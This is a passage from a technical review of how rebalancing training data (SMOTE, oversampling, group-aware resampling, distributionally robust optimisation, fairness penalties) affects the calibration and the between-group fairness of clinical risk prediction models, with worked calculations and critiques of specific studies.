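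Liu hypothesizes that no single factor can reverse SMOTE because it changes the characteristics of patients with the event as well as their number. The table above suggests another reason. If oversampling, whether by plain copying or SMOTE, shifts a flexible model's log-odds by less than ln(k), dividing its odds by k overcorrects. In the intensive care example, dividing the odds by about 21 after random oversampling would leave them roughly eight times too low.

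Recalibration on real patients avoids both difficulties, but it leaves less data for training the model. In Liu's experiment, the AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.835, partly because he reserved 30% of the training data for recalibration. If the outcome is rare, the reserved patients may include very few events.

A simpler kind of recalibration adjusts only the intercept. Carriero and colleagues found that rebalanced models were seldom better calibrated after this adjustment than models trained on the original data. The exceptions were some random forests and support vector machines. The researchers estimated the adjustment from the same patients they used to test the models, so a clinic could expect slightly worse results.

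Liu recommends class weights as a milder alternative because they raised the calibration error only from 0.052 to 0.058. That advice may not apply beyond tree ensembles. Random oversampling also had a small effect in his experiments, raising the error to 0.064, and in logistic regression, weighting events inflates the predicted odds as much as duplicating them does.

### Studies that favour rebalancing

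Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)*, report much better results. They predicted unplanned readmission within 30 days for 7,570 urology patients at a hospital in Amsterdam, 10% of whom were readmitted. They compared six algorithms and tried SMOTE with events making up 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the training data, as well as undersampling and ADASYN, a relative of SMOTE.

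| | Original data | Undersampling | SMOTE, 50% events | ADASYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, logistic regression | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| AUROC, random forest | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| AUROC, neural network | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| AUROC, support vector machine | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Sensitivity, random forest | 8% | 73% | 88% | 91% |
| Precision, random forest | 67% | 74% | 83% | 88% |
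| Brier score, random forest | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The increases in both sensitivity and precision probably don't hold for new patients. If they did, they would be strong evidence for rebalancing, because moving the threshold cannot raise both together like this. Welvaars and colleagues set aside a test set with the original event rate, but they describe calculating performance by cross-validation on each rebalanced data set. Cross-validation splits the data into parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others.

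The models appear to have been scored on rebalanced data. After SMOTE, logistic regression had a sensitivity of 72% and a precision of 71%. If 10% of patients had the event, these results would require a specificity of about 97%, which is hardly plausible for a model with an AUROC of 0.77. With equal numbers of events and non-events, they would require a specificity of only 71%.

Cross-validation after SMOTE also leaks information from the test patients into training, because some synthetic training records lie between real patients in the test fold. Blagus and Lusa (2015) examined this kind of overoptimism in *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation*. Flexible models benefit most from such a leak, which is consistent with the largest gains being in random forests and neural networks. The random forest's AUROC hardly changed with undersampling, which creates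 no synthetic patients.

The gains from undersampling are therefore the most credible in the study. They were 0.04 for neural networks and 0.06 for support vector machines, and Carriero and colleagues also found that support vector machines benefited. Even with these gains, neither model performed as well as a random forest trained on the original data.

Welvaars and colleagues acknowledge that the rebalanced models overestimated risk, but argue that such a model can still be useful if a ward only needs to separate high-risk from low-risk patients. That is reasonable when staff use the ranking alone, for example to review the 20 highest-risk patients each day. It would be unsafe to show the percentages to patients or compare them with a threshold chosen to balance harms.

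Few studies have tested partial rebalancing, and *Tipping the Balance* tested only equal numbers of events and non-events. Partial rebalancing distorts the risks less, but the distortion can still be large. With an event rate of 1%, rebalancing to one event per four non-events makes k about 25 instead of the 99 at full balance, and a true risk of 5% is predicted as 57% instead of 84%. Liu varied the amount of SMOTE from none to full balance in boosted trees. The calibration error rose steadily from 0.082 to 0.089 and the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.864, and he found no ratio that gave a large benefit.

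Rebalancing can also look necessary when the classification threshold is too high. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction for High Health Care Utilizers* reports that random oversampling barely changed the AUROC in a diabetes registry. The researchers still dropped the models trained without oversampling because those models classed almost all patients as non-cases. Because the AUROCs were similar, a lower threshold would probably have made those models just as useful.

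Abdelhay, Shatnawi and colleagues (2025) are reviewing 15 years of research on rebalancing. In their protocol, *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models*, they note that fewer than one in ten of the studies they first screened reported calibration.

### What rebalancing does to patient groups

The methods above do not account for group membership unless a developer applies them to each group separately. In the invented training set, the larger group has 180 events and the smaller group has 10. Oversampling to full balance would raise these counts to about 9,290 and 520, but the smaller group would still contribute 5% of the events, all from the same ten patients. Undersampling would keep those ten patients but only about 19 of the group's 990 patients without the event, so the model would learn about the group from about 29 people.

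Multiplying everyone's odds by k also preserves errors in one group relative to another. If a model gives one group half the odds it should and another group the correct odds, then after rebalancing the first group's odds are still half what they should be relative to the second group's.

Rebalancing changes which patients are flagged just as lowering the threshold for everyone would, and this can widen or narrow a gap in sensitivity. In the earlier example of two groups of 10,000, every patient has a risk of either 30% or 5%. Group A has 1,000 patients at the higher risk and group B has 200. The overall event rate is 6.5%, so k is about 14, and a model trained on balanced data would turn the two risks into 86% and 43%.

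| Training data | Threshold | Equivalent true risk | Sensitivity, group A | Sensitivity, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Balanced | 50% | 6.5% | 40% | 11% |
| Original | 20% | 20% | 40% | 11% |
| Balanced | 20% | 1.7% | 100% | 100% |

At a threshold of 50%, balancing creates a gap of 29 percentage points between the groups, though both are better served than when the model flagged nobody. At a threshold of 20%, balancing removes the gap between them only because the clinic flags all 20,000 patients. The model's ability to tell patients apart is the same in all four rows.

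### A kidney disease model in which survival was the rarer outcome

Smith, Donelan and colleagues (2026) tested how rebalancing affects different patient groups in *The prediction of all-cause mortality in end-stage kidney disease patients*. They used US registry data on 108,975 people whose kidneys had failed and predicted whether each would die during about six years of follow-up. They trained boosted trees on the original data and again on data rebalanced with SMOTE, then compared the results by race, ethnicity, region and how rural the patient's home was.

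The reported accuracy, sensitivity and specificity imply that about 64% of these patients died, so SMOTE created synthetic survivors. This should lower the predicted risks of death, whereas SMOTE raises them when deaths are rare. As expected, sensitivity to death fell and specificity rose. Smith and colleagues give the overall changes as −2.73% and +6.20% in their text, but their table has −2.37% for sensitivity. The table's figure fits the reported change in accuracy if the percentages are relative changes, so the text probably transposes two digits. In absolute terms, sensitivity fell from about 86% to 84% and specificity rose from about 53% to 56%.

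The AUROC fell by only about 0.001, so the model ranked patients almost exactly as before. Smith and colleagues conclude that SMOTE did not improve performance overall or in subpopulations, and they warn that lower sensitivity means missing more high-risk patients. A slightly lower threshold would probably have restored the lost sensitivity and undone the gain in specificity.

| Group | Relative change in sensitivity | Relative change in specificity |
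|---|---|---|
| American Indian | −1.70% | −0.16% |
| Asian | −2.27% | +2.54% |
| Black | −3.89% | +5.66% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | +0.23% | −0.40% |
| Other | +0.69% | −6.06% |
| White | −1.97% | +7.43% |
| Hispanic | −2.71% | +3.73% |
| Non-Hispanic | −2.33% | +7.04% |

Sensitivity fell in 14 of the study's 16 groups, which included groups defined by region and rurality, and specificity rose in 13. The exceptions may have occurred because Smith and colleagues applied SMOTE separately within each racial and ethnic group, so the direction of the shift depended on which outcome was rarer in that group. If slightly more than half of the patients in the "other" category survived, SMOTE would have created synthetic deaths there and raised the predicted risks. Chance could also explain changes this small in the smallest groups, and the table has no confidence intervals.

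Sensitivity fell about twice as much for Black patients as for white patients. If both groups started near the overall value of 86%, SMOTE would have created a sensitivity gap of nearly two percentage points between them.

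## Does rebalancing within patient groups narrow the gaps?

Rebalancing within patient groups narrows gaps in sensitivity between them, sometimes by more than half. It works mainly by raising the predicted risks of the smaller groups, so the clinic flags more of their patients, including many who will not have the event. Lowering the decision threshold for those groups should have much the same effect. Few studies have compared the two methods fairly, and only a few results suggest that a rebalanced model also ranks patients within a group by risk more accurately.

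### How double prioritized correction works

Afrose and colleagues designed double prioritized correction for groups that are small and also have few events. It produces a separate model for each such group. For Black patients in intensive care, the steps are:

1. Start with the training data for all patients and add a copy of every Black patient who died. Repeat this up to 19 times. With the original, this gives 20 training sets, in which each of these deaths appears between 1 and 20 times.
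2. Train a candidate model on each training set.
3. Recalibrate each candidate's predicted risks by isotonic regression on the validation set, which contains no copies and includes patients of every race.
4. Choose a threshold on all patients as for the uncorrected model, first by F1 score and then by balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity).
5. Take the three candidates with the highest balanced accuracy and select the one with the highest AUPRC among Black patients.
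6. Use the selected model for Black patients only.

The training data include everyone because a model trained only on one small group did worse than the original on almost every measure.

A second version, prioritized reweighting, multiplies the weight of the group's events by a number from 1 to 20 instead of copying them, then selects a model in the same way. The two versions gave similar results. In the breast cancer data, reweighting raised sensitivity to death from 0.617 to 0.802 for Asian patients, and copying raised it to 0.78. For patients aged 40 to 50, reweighting raised it from 0.577 to 0.763, and copying raised it to 0.75. Standard reweighting, which gives extra weight to every event regardless of group, barely changed the results for either group.

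### Results in intensive care and cancer

On MIMIC-III, double prioritized correction raised sensitivity for predicting death by 6.0% to 38.0% in the four groups that Afrose and colleagues examined most closely: Black patients, Asian patients, patients under 30 and patients aged 90 or over. These gains are relative, so the 29.4% gain for the oldest group was a rise from 0.51 to 0.66. The largest gain in the breast cancer data was 29.6%. Such gains are uncertain when groups are small. The MIMIC-III test set included about 30 deaths of Black patients, so a rise in sensitivity from 0.50 to 0.60 would mean correctly predicting three more deaths.

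The ratio of the highest group sensitivity to the lowest fell by 14.8% to 23.9% compared with the original model. It was also lower than with any of eight existing sampling methods in these two tasks. The table shows the differences, from the closest method to the worst.

| Task | Ratio between racial groups | Ratio between age groups |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 10.2% (ADASYN) to 64.3% (Distant) | 5.6% (random oversampling) to 34.5% (Distant) |
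| Death within five years of breast cancer | 14.3% (random undersampling) to 37.7% (Distant) | 23.3% (NearMiss1) to 88.0% (Distant) |

Distant is an undersampling method that chooses which non-events to keep based on their distance from events. None of the eight methods accounts for patient groups. In models predicting deaths in hospital, SMOTE, ADASYN and a related method called Gamma did little to reduce disparities by race or age, and Gamma made some worse. In the breast cancer data, SMOTE slightly lowered sensitivity for Hispanic patients, Asian patients and those aged 40 to 50.

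The correction also lowered balanced accuracy for patients under 30, because the model wrongly predicted death for more survivors. The method doesn't suit a group in which the event is common, such as breast cancer patients aged 90 or over, because copying the records of those who died would make the data less balanced. A hospital would also have to train 20 candidate models for each group and maintain several models. A Black patient aged 92 belongs to two of the groups, so staff would need a rule for choosing between two predictions.

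### Suicide deaths after emergency visits

Reeves, Bhat and Goldman-Mellor (2022), in *Resampling to address inequities in predictive modeling of suicide deaths*, rebalanced data on a much rarer outcome. They used 35.4 million visits, for any complaint, to California emergency departments between 2009 and 2012. A visit counted as an event if the patient died by suicide by the end of 2013. About 0.11% of visits (37,661, by 9,364 patients) were events. The predictors for each visit came only from that visit's administrative record.

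The researchers compared three ways of building the training set:

- Blind resampling keeps equal numbers of events and non-events and ignores race and ethnicity.
- Separate resampling does the same within each racial or ethnic group and trains one model per group.
- Equity resampling draws 7,500 visits, with replacement, from each of the eight combinations of four groups and two outcomes. It trains one model on all 60,000.

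They set each model's threshold to give a specificity of about 0.76 in training. The table shows the difference between the highest and lowest group sensitivity in the test data, averaged over ten runs.

| Algorithm | Blind | Separate | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Boosted trees | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Random forest | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

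Both group-aware methods cut the range by more than half with every algorithm. The next table shows how this happened with logistic regression. Its last column is calculated from each group's sensitivity, specificity and event rate.

| Group | Sensitivity, Blind → Equity | Specificity, Blind → Equity | AUROC, Blind → Equity | Flags per correct flag, Blind → Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.76 → 0.61 | 0.57 → 0.71 | 0.73 → 0.72 | about 350 → 300 |
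| Asian | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.76 | about 340 → 580 |
| Hispanic | 0.32 → 0.63 | 0.94 → 0.76 | 0.77 → 0.77 | about 390 → 790 |
| Black | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.93 → 0.78 | 0.73 → 0.71 | about 500 → 900 |

With equity resampling, the model caught more suicides among Asian, Hispanic and Black patients and fewer among white patients. About three-quarters of the events were visits by white patients, so the losses outweighed the gains. Based on the rates in the table, estimated overall sensitivity across these four groups fell from about 66% to 61%, although the model flagged about a quarter of visits either way. Someone who values equal sensitivity might accept this loss.

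The AUROC barely changed. Across four algorithms and four groups, Equity resampling raised it in only one of 16 comparisons, by 0.01. Separate models never raised it, and they lowered it by 0.04 to 0.07 for Black patients. The models flagged more patients in some groups and fewer in others, but they did not get better at identifying which patients within a group would die by suicide.

Equity resampling also wastes data. The training set would contain roughly 16,800 events among white patients, and the method uses fewer than half of them. It would contain only about 1,260 events among Black patients, so the method uses each about six times on average. Reeves and colleagues trained no model for Native American patients because they considered 264 events too few to generalise from, although this group had the highest event rate.

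### Copying a group's events lowers its threshold

The odds calculation for rebalancing a whole data set also works within one group. Suppose the model knows which group each patient belongs to, and each of the group's events appears k times in the training data. A model that fits well multiplies the odds by k for members of that group and leaves everyone else's alone. It flags a member with true risk q at threshold t when

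k × q / (1 − q) ≥ t / (1 − t), which is the same as q ≥ t / (t + k(1 − t))

With k = 5 and a threshold of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 / (0.5 + 2.5), or about 0.17. A clinic could therefore flag the same patients by training on the original data and using a threshold of 0.17 for that group and 0.5 for the others.

| Times each event appears | Threshold of 0.5 becomes | Threshold of 0.24 becomes | Threshold of 0.10 becomes |
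|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.059 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 0.0055 |

The middle threshold, 0.24, is the earlier estimate for the MIMIC-III model.

In the earlier example of three risk tiers, the group-aware model caught 80% of the events in group A but only 50% in group B at a threshold of 10%. Suppose a developer retrains the model with each of group B's events appearing five times.

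| Group B | Original data | Each event appears five times |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 50% | 80% |
| Specificity | 95% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.5% | 80% |
| Precision | 17% | 7.5% |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Average predicted risk (true value 2.0%) | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| Net benefit per 1,000 patients | 4.6 | −5.8 |

After rebalancing within groups, the gap in sensitivity disappears and balanced accuracy improves, but net benefit in group B turns negative, as it did with the group-blind model. Balanced accuracy improves because it weights sensitivity and specificity equally. Group B has 49 non-events for every event, so equal weighting counts a missed event as 49 times as bad as a false alarm, whereas a clinic that chooses a 10% threshold considers it only nine times as bad.

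The inflated risks would matter less if the group's recorded event rate were too low, as it may be for suicides among Black people. But Equity resampling removes the entire difference in recorded event rates, which multiplies Black patients' odds by about 3.4 relative to white patients'. Counting every undetermined death in the national records as a suicide would raise the Black rate relative to the white rate by a factor of only about 1.2.

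Recalibration may not correct the predictions either. Afrose and colleagues recalibrate on all patients together, so two patients with the same score get the same risk whatever their group. Suppose 100 patients in the validation set score 20%. Ten belong to the group whose events appear five times, and their true risk is 4.8%. The other 90 have a true risk of 20%. About 18.5% of the 100 have the event, so recalibration gives them all a risk of 18.5%, almost four times the true risk of the ten. Recalibrating within the group would correct this, but it would also undo much of the gain in sensitivity at a shared threshold.

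### Signs of a moved threshold in the cancer models

The cancer models include race and age among their predictors, so the equivalence should apply to them fairly well, and several of the results fit it. Standard reweighting had almost no effect. It raises everyone's odds by the same factor, and recalibration on all patients reverses that increase. Prioritized reweighting had a large effect. It raises one group's odds relative to the others', a change that recalibration mostly leaves in place.

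The predictor rankings also changed as expected. In the breast cancer model built for Asian patients, two codes for race ranked fifth and sixth. In the lung cancer model built for Black patients, race ranked 16th, whereas it was not among the top 18 predictors in the original model. This pattern is consistent with a model that has learned to add a fixed amount to one group's risk, but also with one that has learned something more useful about the group.

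Afrose and colleagues also tested each model on groups it was not built for. Among Asian patients with breast cancer, the model built for them had a sensitivity of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the original model, 0.58 for the model built for Hispanic patients and 0.55 for the one built for Black patients. In five of six groups, the model built for that group had the highest sensitivity. They conclude that small groups need specialised models. However, raising only Asian patients' predicted odds would produce the same result, because it would lower the effective threshold just for them.

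### When the model cannot see the group

The MIMIC-III models don't include race or age, so they can't simply raise one group's odds. Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, derive what happens instead. Among all the events with a given kind of record, let w be the share that belong to the group. If each of the group's events appears k times, the odds for everyone with that kind of record are multiplied by

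1 + (k − 1) × w

If the record reveals the group, w is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else, so the simple equivalence holds again. If Black patients account for a tenth of the deaths with a given record, including each of those deaths 20 times in the training data multiplies the odds by 2.9 for every patient with that record, whatever their race. If they account for 30%, the odds are multiplied by 6.7.

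When w is the same for every kind of record, everyone's predicted odds rise equally and recalibration undoes the change. When w varies, patients whose records resemble those of Black patients who died move up the ranking. This could improve the model if it had underestimated these patients' risk, or make it worse if it hadn't. The threshold argument therefore doesn't fully explain the MIMIC-III gains.

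The tests across groups are less encouraging. For deaths in hospital, a group's own model had the highest sensitivity in only three of the six groups. The model built for Black patients identified more deaths among both Hispanic and Asian patients than those groups' own models did. This suggests that some of the gains came from the choice of threshold or from chance rather than from learning about a particular group.

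### Comparisons with group thresholds

Afrose and colleagues compared their method, double prioritized correction, with separate thresholds for each group, and their method looked far better. On MIMIC-III, its sensitivity was 200.4% higher for patients under 30, 163.4% higher for Black patients and 75.2% higher for Asian patients. In the breast cancer data, the differences were 27% to 31%. The researchers conclude that adjusting thresholds is not enough.

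But the researchers chose the group thresholds by the same rule as before, F1 score and then balanced accuracy, applied to each group's validation data, rather than to raise sensitivity. The published figures imply that this lowered sensitivity for Black patients. Their sensitivity was 0.50 with the shared threshold and at most 0.69 after double prioritized correction. Since the correction's sensitivity was 163.4% higher than the group threshold's, the group threshold gave 0.26 or less. The group threshold was therefore stricter than the shared one, whereas a clinic that wanted to catch more deaths would have made it less strict.

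A fair test would lower the original model's threshold for Black patients until its specificity matched that of the corrected model, then compare sensitivities. The researchers point out that small validation sets make a group's own threshold unreliable, but double prioritized correction is also affected because it uses the same few patients to choose among candidates by AUPRC.

Outside health care, *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (Gittlin, 2025) compared group thresholds more directly with synthetic data, using data on credit card defaults and incomes. The synthetic methods included SMOTE applied within each group and CT-GAN, a neural network that generates synthetic rows for a table. In logistic regression on the credit data, balanced accuracy was 0.687 with group thresholds and the original data, 0.650 with SMOTE at the default threshold, and 0.663 with SMOTE and group thresholds. The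 income results were less clear for the worst-served group, where one boosted-tree model reached 0.765 with thresholds alone and 0.800 with CT-GAN and thresholds. Events made up more than a fifth of each data set, so the results may not carry over to rare outcomes.

Theory supports treating these methods as alternatives. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) develops one method that resamples by group, one that changes the penalty for errors by group, and one that adjusts a trained model's decisions. All three are designed to produce the same classifier, the most accurate one that satisfies a chosen limit on disparity.

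The equivalence can fail when a model is too simple for the data. If a logistic regression can't fit every group well, a better fit for one group can mean a worse fit for another, and giving one group more weight changes that trade-off. Ma and colleagues simulated two groups and used SMOTE to equalise the number of patients in all four combinations of group and outcome. This cut the gap in sensitivity from 0.280 to 0.214 and raised the AUROC from 0.771 to 0.813. Changing a threshold can't raise an AUROC. However, this AUROC was calculated across both groups together, so some of the increase may reflect better ranking of patients in one group relative to patients in the other, rather than better ranking within each group.

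They also combined rebalancing with group thresholds on the COMPAS data about reoffending. Full balancing sometimes did worse than leaving the training data unchanged. A more selective method did better than both. It searched for how many synthetic records to add to each combination of group and outcome, and rejected any mix that reduced accuracy too much. Rebalancing may therefore improve on group thresholds alone, but the evidence comes from simulations and criminal justice data.

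Clinical studies seldom compare resampling with class weights or a tuned threshold. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* examined the full text of 110 applications of resampling in medicine and other fields. Nine made this comparison, and two assessed calibration. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies, including those on double prioritized correction and Equity resampling, and 85% of them reported an effective reduction in bias. All 35 measured success by differences between groups, and lowering one group's effective threshold would count as success on many such measures. None tested its method in clinical use.

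### Synthetic patients for small groups

Newer methods generate synthetic patients with neural networks, which can learn how hundreds of variables vary together. In principle, they could do more than copy real records. For example, they could use patterns from the whole population to generate kinds of patient missing from a small group's few records. But Ma and colleagues point out that with a perfect generator and unlimited data, adding synthetic events has the same effect as reweighting real ones. Any advantage must therefore come from helping a model learn from limited data.

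Theodorou, Danek and colleagues (2025), in *Improving medical machine learning models with generative balancing for equity and excellence*, trained a language model on hospital records and used it to generate synthetic ones until every combination of group and outcome was equally common. They tested the method, FairPlay, on predicting deaths in eICU and in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. The table gives the average F1 score of the smaller groups divided by that of the largest group, so 1 means no gap.

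| Comparison | Original data | Undersampling | FairPlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, eICU | 0.772 | 0.961 | 1.038 |
| Sex, eICU | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| Race, MIMIC-IV | 1.217 | 1.203 | 1.197 |
| Insurance, MIMIC-IV | 0.907 | 0.922 | 0.923 |

FairPlay moved every ratio closer to 1, but undersampling, which discards patients, did almost exactly as well. FairPlay's advantage was higher scores. When the researchers balanced only deaths and survivors, FairPlay raised the average F1 score from 0.376 to 0.457 in eICU, compared with 0.442 for undersampling. In MIMIC-IV, FairPlay raised it from 0.296 to 0.329, while undersampling lowered it to 0.109. The 0.109 is odd because flagging every visit would score about 0.13 or more, so undersampling may not have been tested properly there.

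A rise in F1 is better evidence than a rise in sensitivity alone, but F1 also depends heavily on the threshold. Theodorou and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method, FairPlay, needs no threshold tuning, and they acknowledge that it maintained the AUROC but did not raise it. Lowering the threshold on the original models might have produced much of the same gain without inflating the predicted risks.

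The best evidence that synthetic patients can improve ranking comes from Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness*. They predicted whether each patient's last blood lactate measurement, a sign of poor circulation, would exceed a clinical cutoff, using Black and white patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III. They then added synthetic Black patients until the two groups were the same size.

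| | AUROC, real data | AUROC, with synthetic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 0.569 | 0.620 |
| White patients | 0.652 | 0.643 |
| Gap | 0.083 | 0.025 |

The reduction in the gap was statistically significant (p = 0.024), and a change of threshold couldn't have caused it. But the researchers generated synthetic data five times and tested the models on one fixed set of patients, so the p-value may not reflect how much the result would vary with other patients. They didn't report this test for simple copying or reweighting of Black patients' records, either of which might have helped as much. Even the improved model ranked Black patients by risk only modestly better than chance, and AUROC doesn't measure whether its predicted risks were accurate.

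*SynthCraft*, which describes an AI assistant for generating synthetic health data, found no benefit from rebalancing when predicting self-reported heart attacks in NHANES, a US health survey. Adding synthetic people from particular ethnic groups lowered the AUROC, both overall and within groups, with every generator tried. The models trained on real data already had AUROCs above 0.8 and performed similarly across groups, so there was little room for improvement.

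## Do training methods designed for the worst-served group do better?

Training methods designed for the worst-served group rarely do better than a pooled model on health records. In the largest comparison, by Pfohl and colleagues, almost no method beat the pooled model for any patient group. Penalties that push a model towards equal error rates usually made its predictions worse for every group. More patients, more informative predictors and models pretrained on millions of records are more promising, although evidence for them is limited.

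### Four alternatives to a pooled model

Pfohl and colleagues tested four ways to give smaller or worse-served groups more influence:

- Separate models: each group gets its own model, trained only on its own patients. The model can fit that group's pattern of illness, but at Stanford the one for Black patients would have only about 100 deaths to learn from.
- Balanced batches: every batch of 512 training records contains equal numbers from each group. A random batch of Stanford patients has about 20 Black patients, while a batch balanced across five racial and ethnic groups has about 102.
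- Worst-group selection: developers train many versions of the model on all patients and keep the one that does best in its own worst group, judged by loss or by AUROC.
- Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO): training minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss.

### How distributionally robust optimisation works

Let L₁, L₂ and so on be the average loss in each group, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be weights that are never negative and add up to 1. DRO looks for the model that achieves

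min over models of [ max over weights of (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …) ]

Pooled training weights each group's loss by its share of the patients. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) instead uses the weights that make the weighted average loss largest. That average can't exceed the highest group loss, so the maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, as *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains.

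In practice, the algorithm shifts the weights gradually. After each batch it updates the weight of every group k:

new wₖ = wₖ × exp(ηLₖ) / [sum of the same product over all groups]

Here η sets how fast the weights change. The algorithm then adjusts the model to reduce the reweighted loss, and repeats. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.10 and 0.30. With η = 1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.55 after one batch. If the losses stayed the same, the weights would be 0.12 and 0.88 after ten batches. As the model improves for the second group, the losses move closer together and the weights change more slowly.

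DRO can also fail in large neural networks. When a network fits its training data perfectly, its loss is close to zero in every group, so DRO has no high-loss group to give more weight. The network may still do badly for one group of new patients. According to *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), DRO performed well for the worst group in such networks when developers used strong regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

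### The group with the highest loss may not be the worst served

DRO identifies the worst-served group by its loss, which depends heavily on the event rate. If Stanford's youngest and oldest patients kept the losses implied by their death rates alone (0.041 and 0.170), DRO with η = 1 would give the older group more than 99.99% of the two groups' combined weight within 100 batches. Yet the pooled model ranked patients equally poorly in both groups, with an AUROC of 0.73 in each.

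Pfohl and colleagues therefore tested five versions of DRO. One used the plain loss, and another subtracted the part of the loss that comes from the event rate. Two adjusted for group size, one favouring small groups and the other large groups. The fifth used 1 − AUROC to set the group weights but still trained the model on the log loss.

AUROC avoids the problem with event rates, but calculating it requires enough events. A batch of 512 patients balanced across six age groups has about 85 patients aged 18 to 30. At their death rate, about 55% of batches would have no deaths in that group, so its AUROC would often be undefined if calculated batch by batch.

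### Five prediction tasks in three databases

Pfohl and colleagues tested the methods on five tasks. In Stanford's STARR database, they predicted death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. In MIMIC-III (21,139 patients) and eICU (30,680 patients), they predicted death in hospital using data from the first 48 hours of intensive care. They defined groups by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity, and compared the methods with the pooled model on AUROC, calibration error and average loss.

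The pooled model predicted deaths best in both intensive care databases, overall and in every group. No method improved on it for readmission. For long stays, separate models and some versions of distributionally robust optimization improved overall calibration but not the loss.

Most of the exceptions concerned deaths at Stanford. The table shows the main ones, with calibration error in percentage points.

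| Method | Group | Change from the pooled model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced batches | Black patients | Calibration error −0.35 (−0.89 to −0.05) |
| Separate models | Aged 18 to 30 | Calibration error −0.30 (−0.52 to −0.06) |
| Separate models | Aged 30 to 45 | Calibration error −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.16) |
| DRO | Aged 75 to 90 | Calibration error −0.37 (−0.57 to −0.05) |
| Worst-group selection by AUROC | Other race or ethnicity | AUROC +0.013 (0.003 to 0.027) |
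| Worst-group selection by AUROC | Women | AUROC +0.007 (0.0002 to 0.015) |

The improvement for Black patients would be useful if it is real, because it roughly halves a calibration error of 0.65 percentage points in a group with a death rate of 2%. But some of these exceptions are probably due to chance. This task alone involved 234 comparisons (13 groups, three measures and six alternatives to the pooled model). If no alternative were truly better or worse, about six comparisons would still show a significant improvement, and the researchers report about eight. This is only a rough guide, because the comparisons overlap.

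Choosing the model with the highest worst-group AUROC raised the overall AUROC by about 0.007 but not the worst group's, and it increased the overall calibration error. The overall gain may have come from using AUROC rather than from focusing on the worst group, since the researchers chose the pooled model by its average loss. Selecting for the worst group is also unreliable when that group has few events, and the validation set had only about 20 deaths among Black patients.

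When the groups were age bands, DRO increased the loss and the calibration error and lowered the AUROC, especially for younger patients. The version that subtracted the effect of the event rate worsened performance the least, which is consistent with plain DRO putting too much weight on older patients. The AUROC version worsened performance the most. Separate models, balanced batches and worst-group selection typically outperformed DRO and needed less tuning.

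The study could have missed small benefits. The interval for women's AUROC gain, based on about 490 deaths, extends about 0.007 either side of its centre. With only 40 deaths among Black patients, a comparable interval for them would extend about 0.026 either side, so a gain of 0.02 would probably not have been significant. The researchers also trained DRO with the network size, learning rate and dropout that suited the pooled model, which may have put DRO at a disadvantage. They note that the alternatives might help more with simpler models, smaller cohorts or more extreme differences in group size.

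### Penalties for unequal predictions

Another approach is to penalise differences between groups directly. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, trained neural networks to minimise

average loss + λR

where R measures how much the predicted risks differ between groups and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tried three definitions of a difference:

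- Demographic parity compares the predicted risks of all patients in each group.
- Equal opportunity compares only patients who have the event.
- Equalised odds compares patients who have the event and, separately, those who don't.

Demographic parity makes little sense for predicting deaths when groups have different death rates. If the model gave Stanford patients of every age an average risk of 2.1%, its average prediction would be triple the actual death rate for those aged 18 to 30 and half the rate for those aged 75 to 90. The other two definitions are closer to equal error rates, but Kleinberg and colleagues' proof implies that they generally conflict with calibration when event rates differ. A model can also satisfy all three by giving everyone the same risk, but then R is zero and the predictions are useless.

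The researchers tested the penalties in 25 combinations of database, outcome and type of group. The data came from STARR, MIMIC-III and Optum, a US insurance claims database from which they used the records of 8.1 million patients. As they strengthened the penalties for equal opportunity or equalised odds, AUROC, average precision (a form of AUPRC) and loss got steadily worse in all groups, with few exceptions. Calibration within groups generally worsened too. In one case, the equal opportunity penalty slightly increased the difference it was meant to reduce, between men and women in predicted readmission risk.

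The demographic parity penalty had more mixed effects and sometimes helped. For predicting readmission at Stanford, the unpenalised model had an AUROC of 0.66 for Black patients, the lowest of any racial or ethnic group. One strength of the penalty raised this to 0.69. However, the test set had only about 45 readmissions of Black patients, and the improvement was one of many results from six forms of penalty at ten strengths each.

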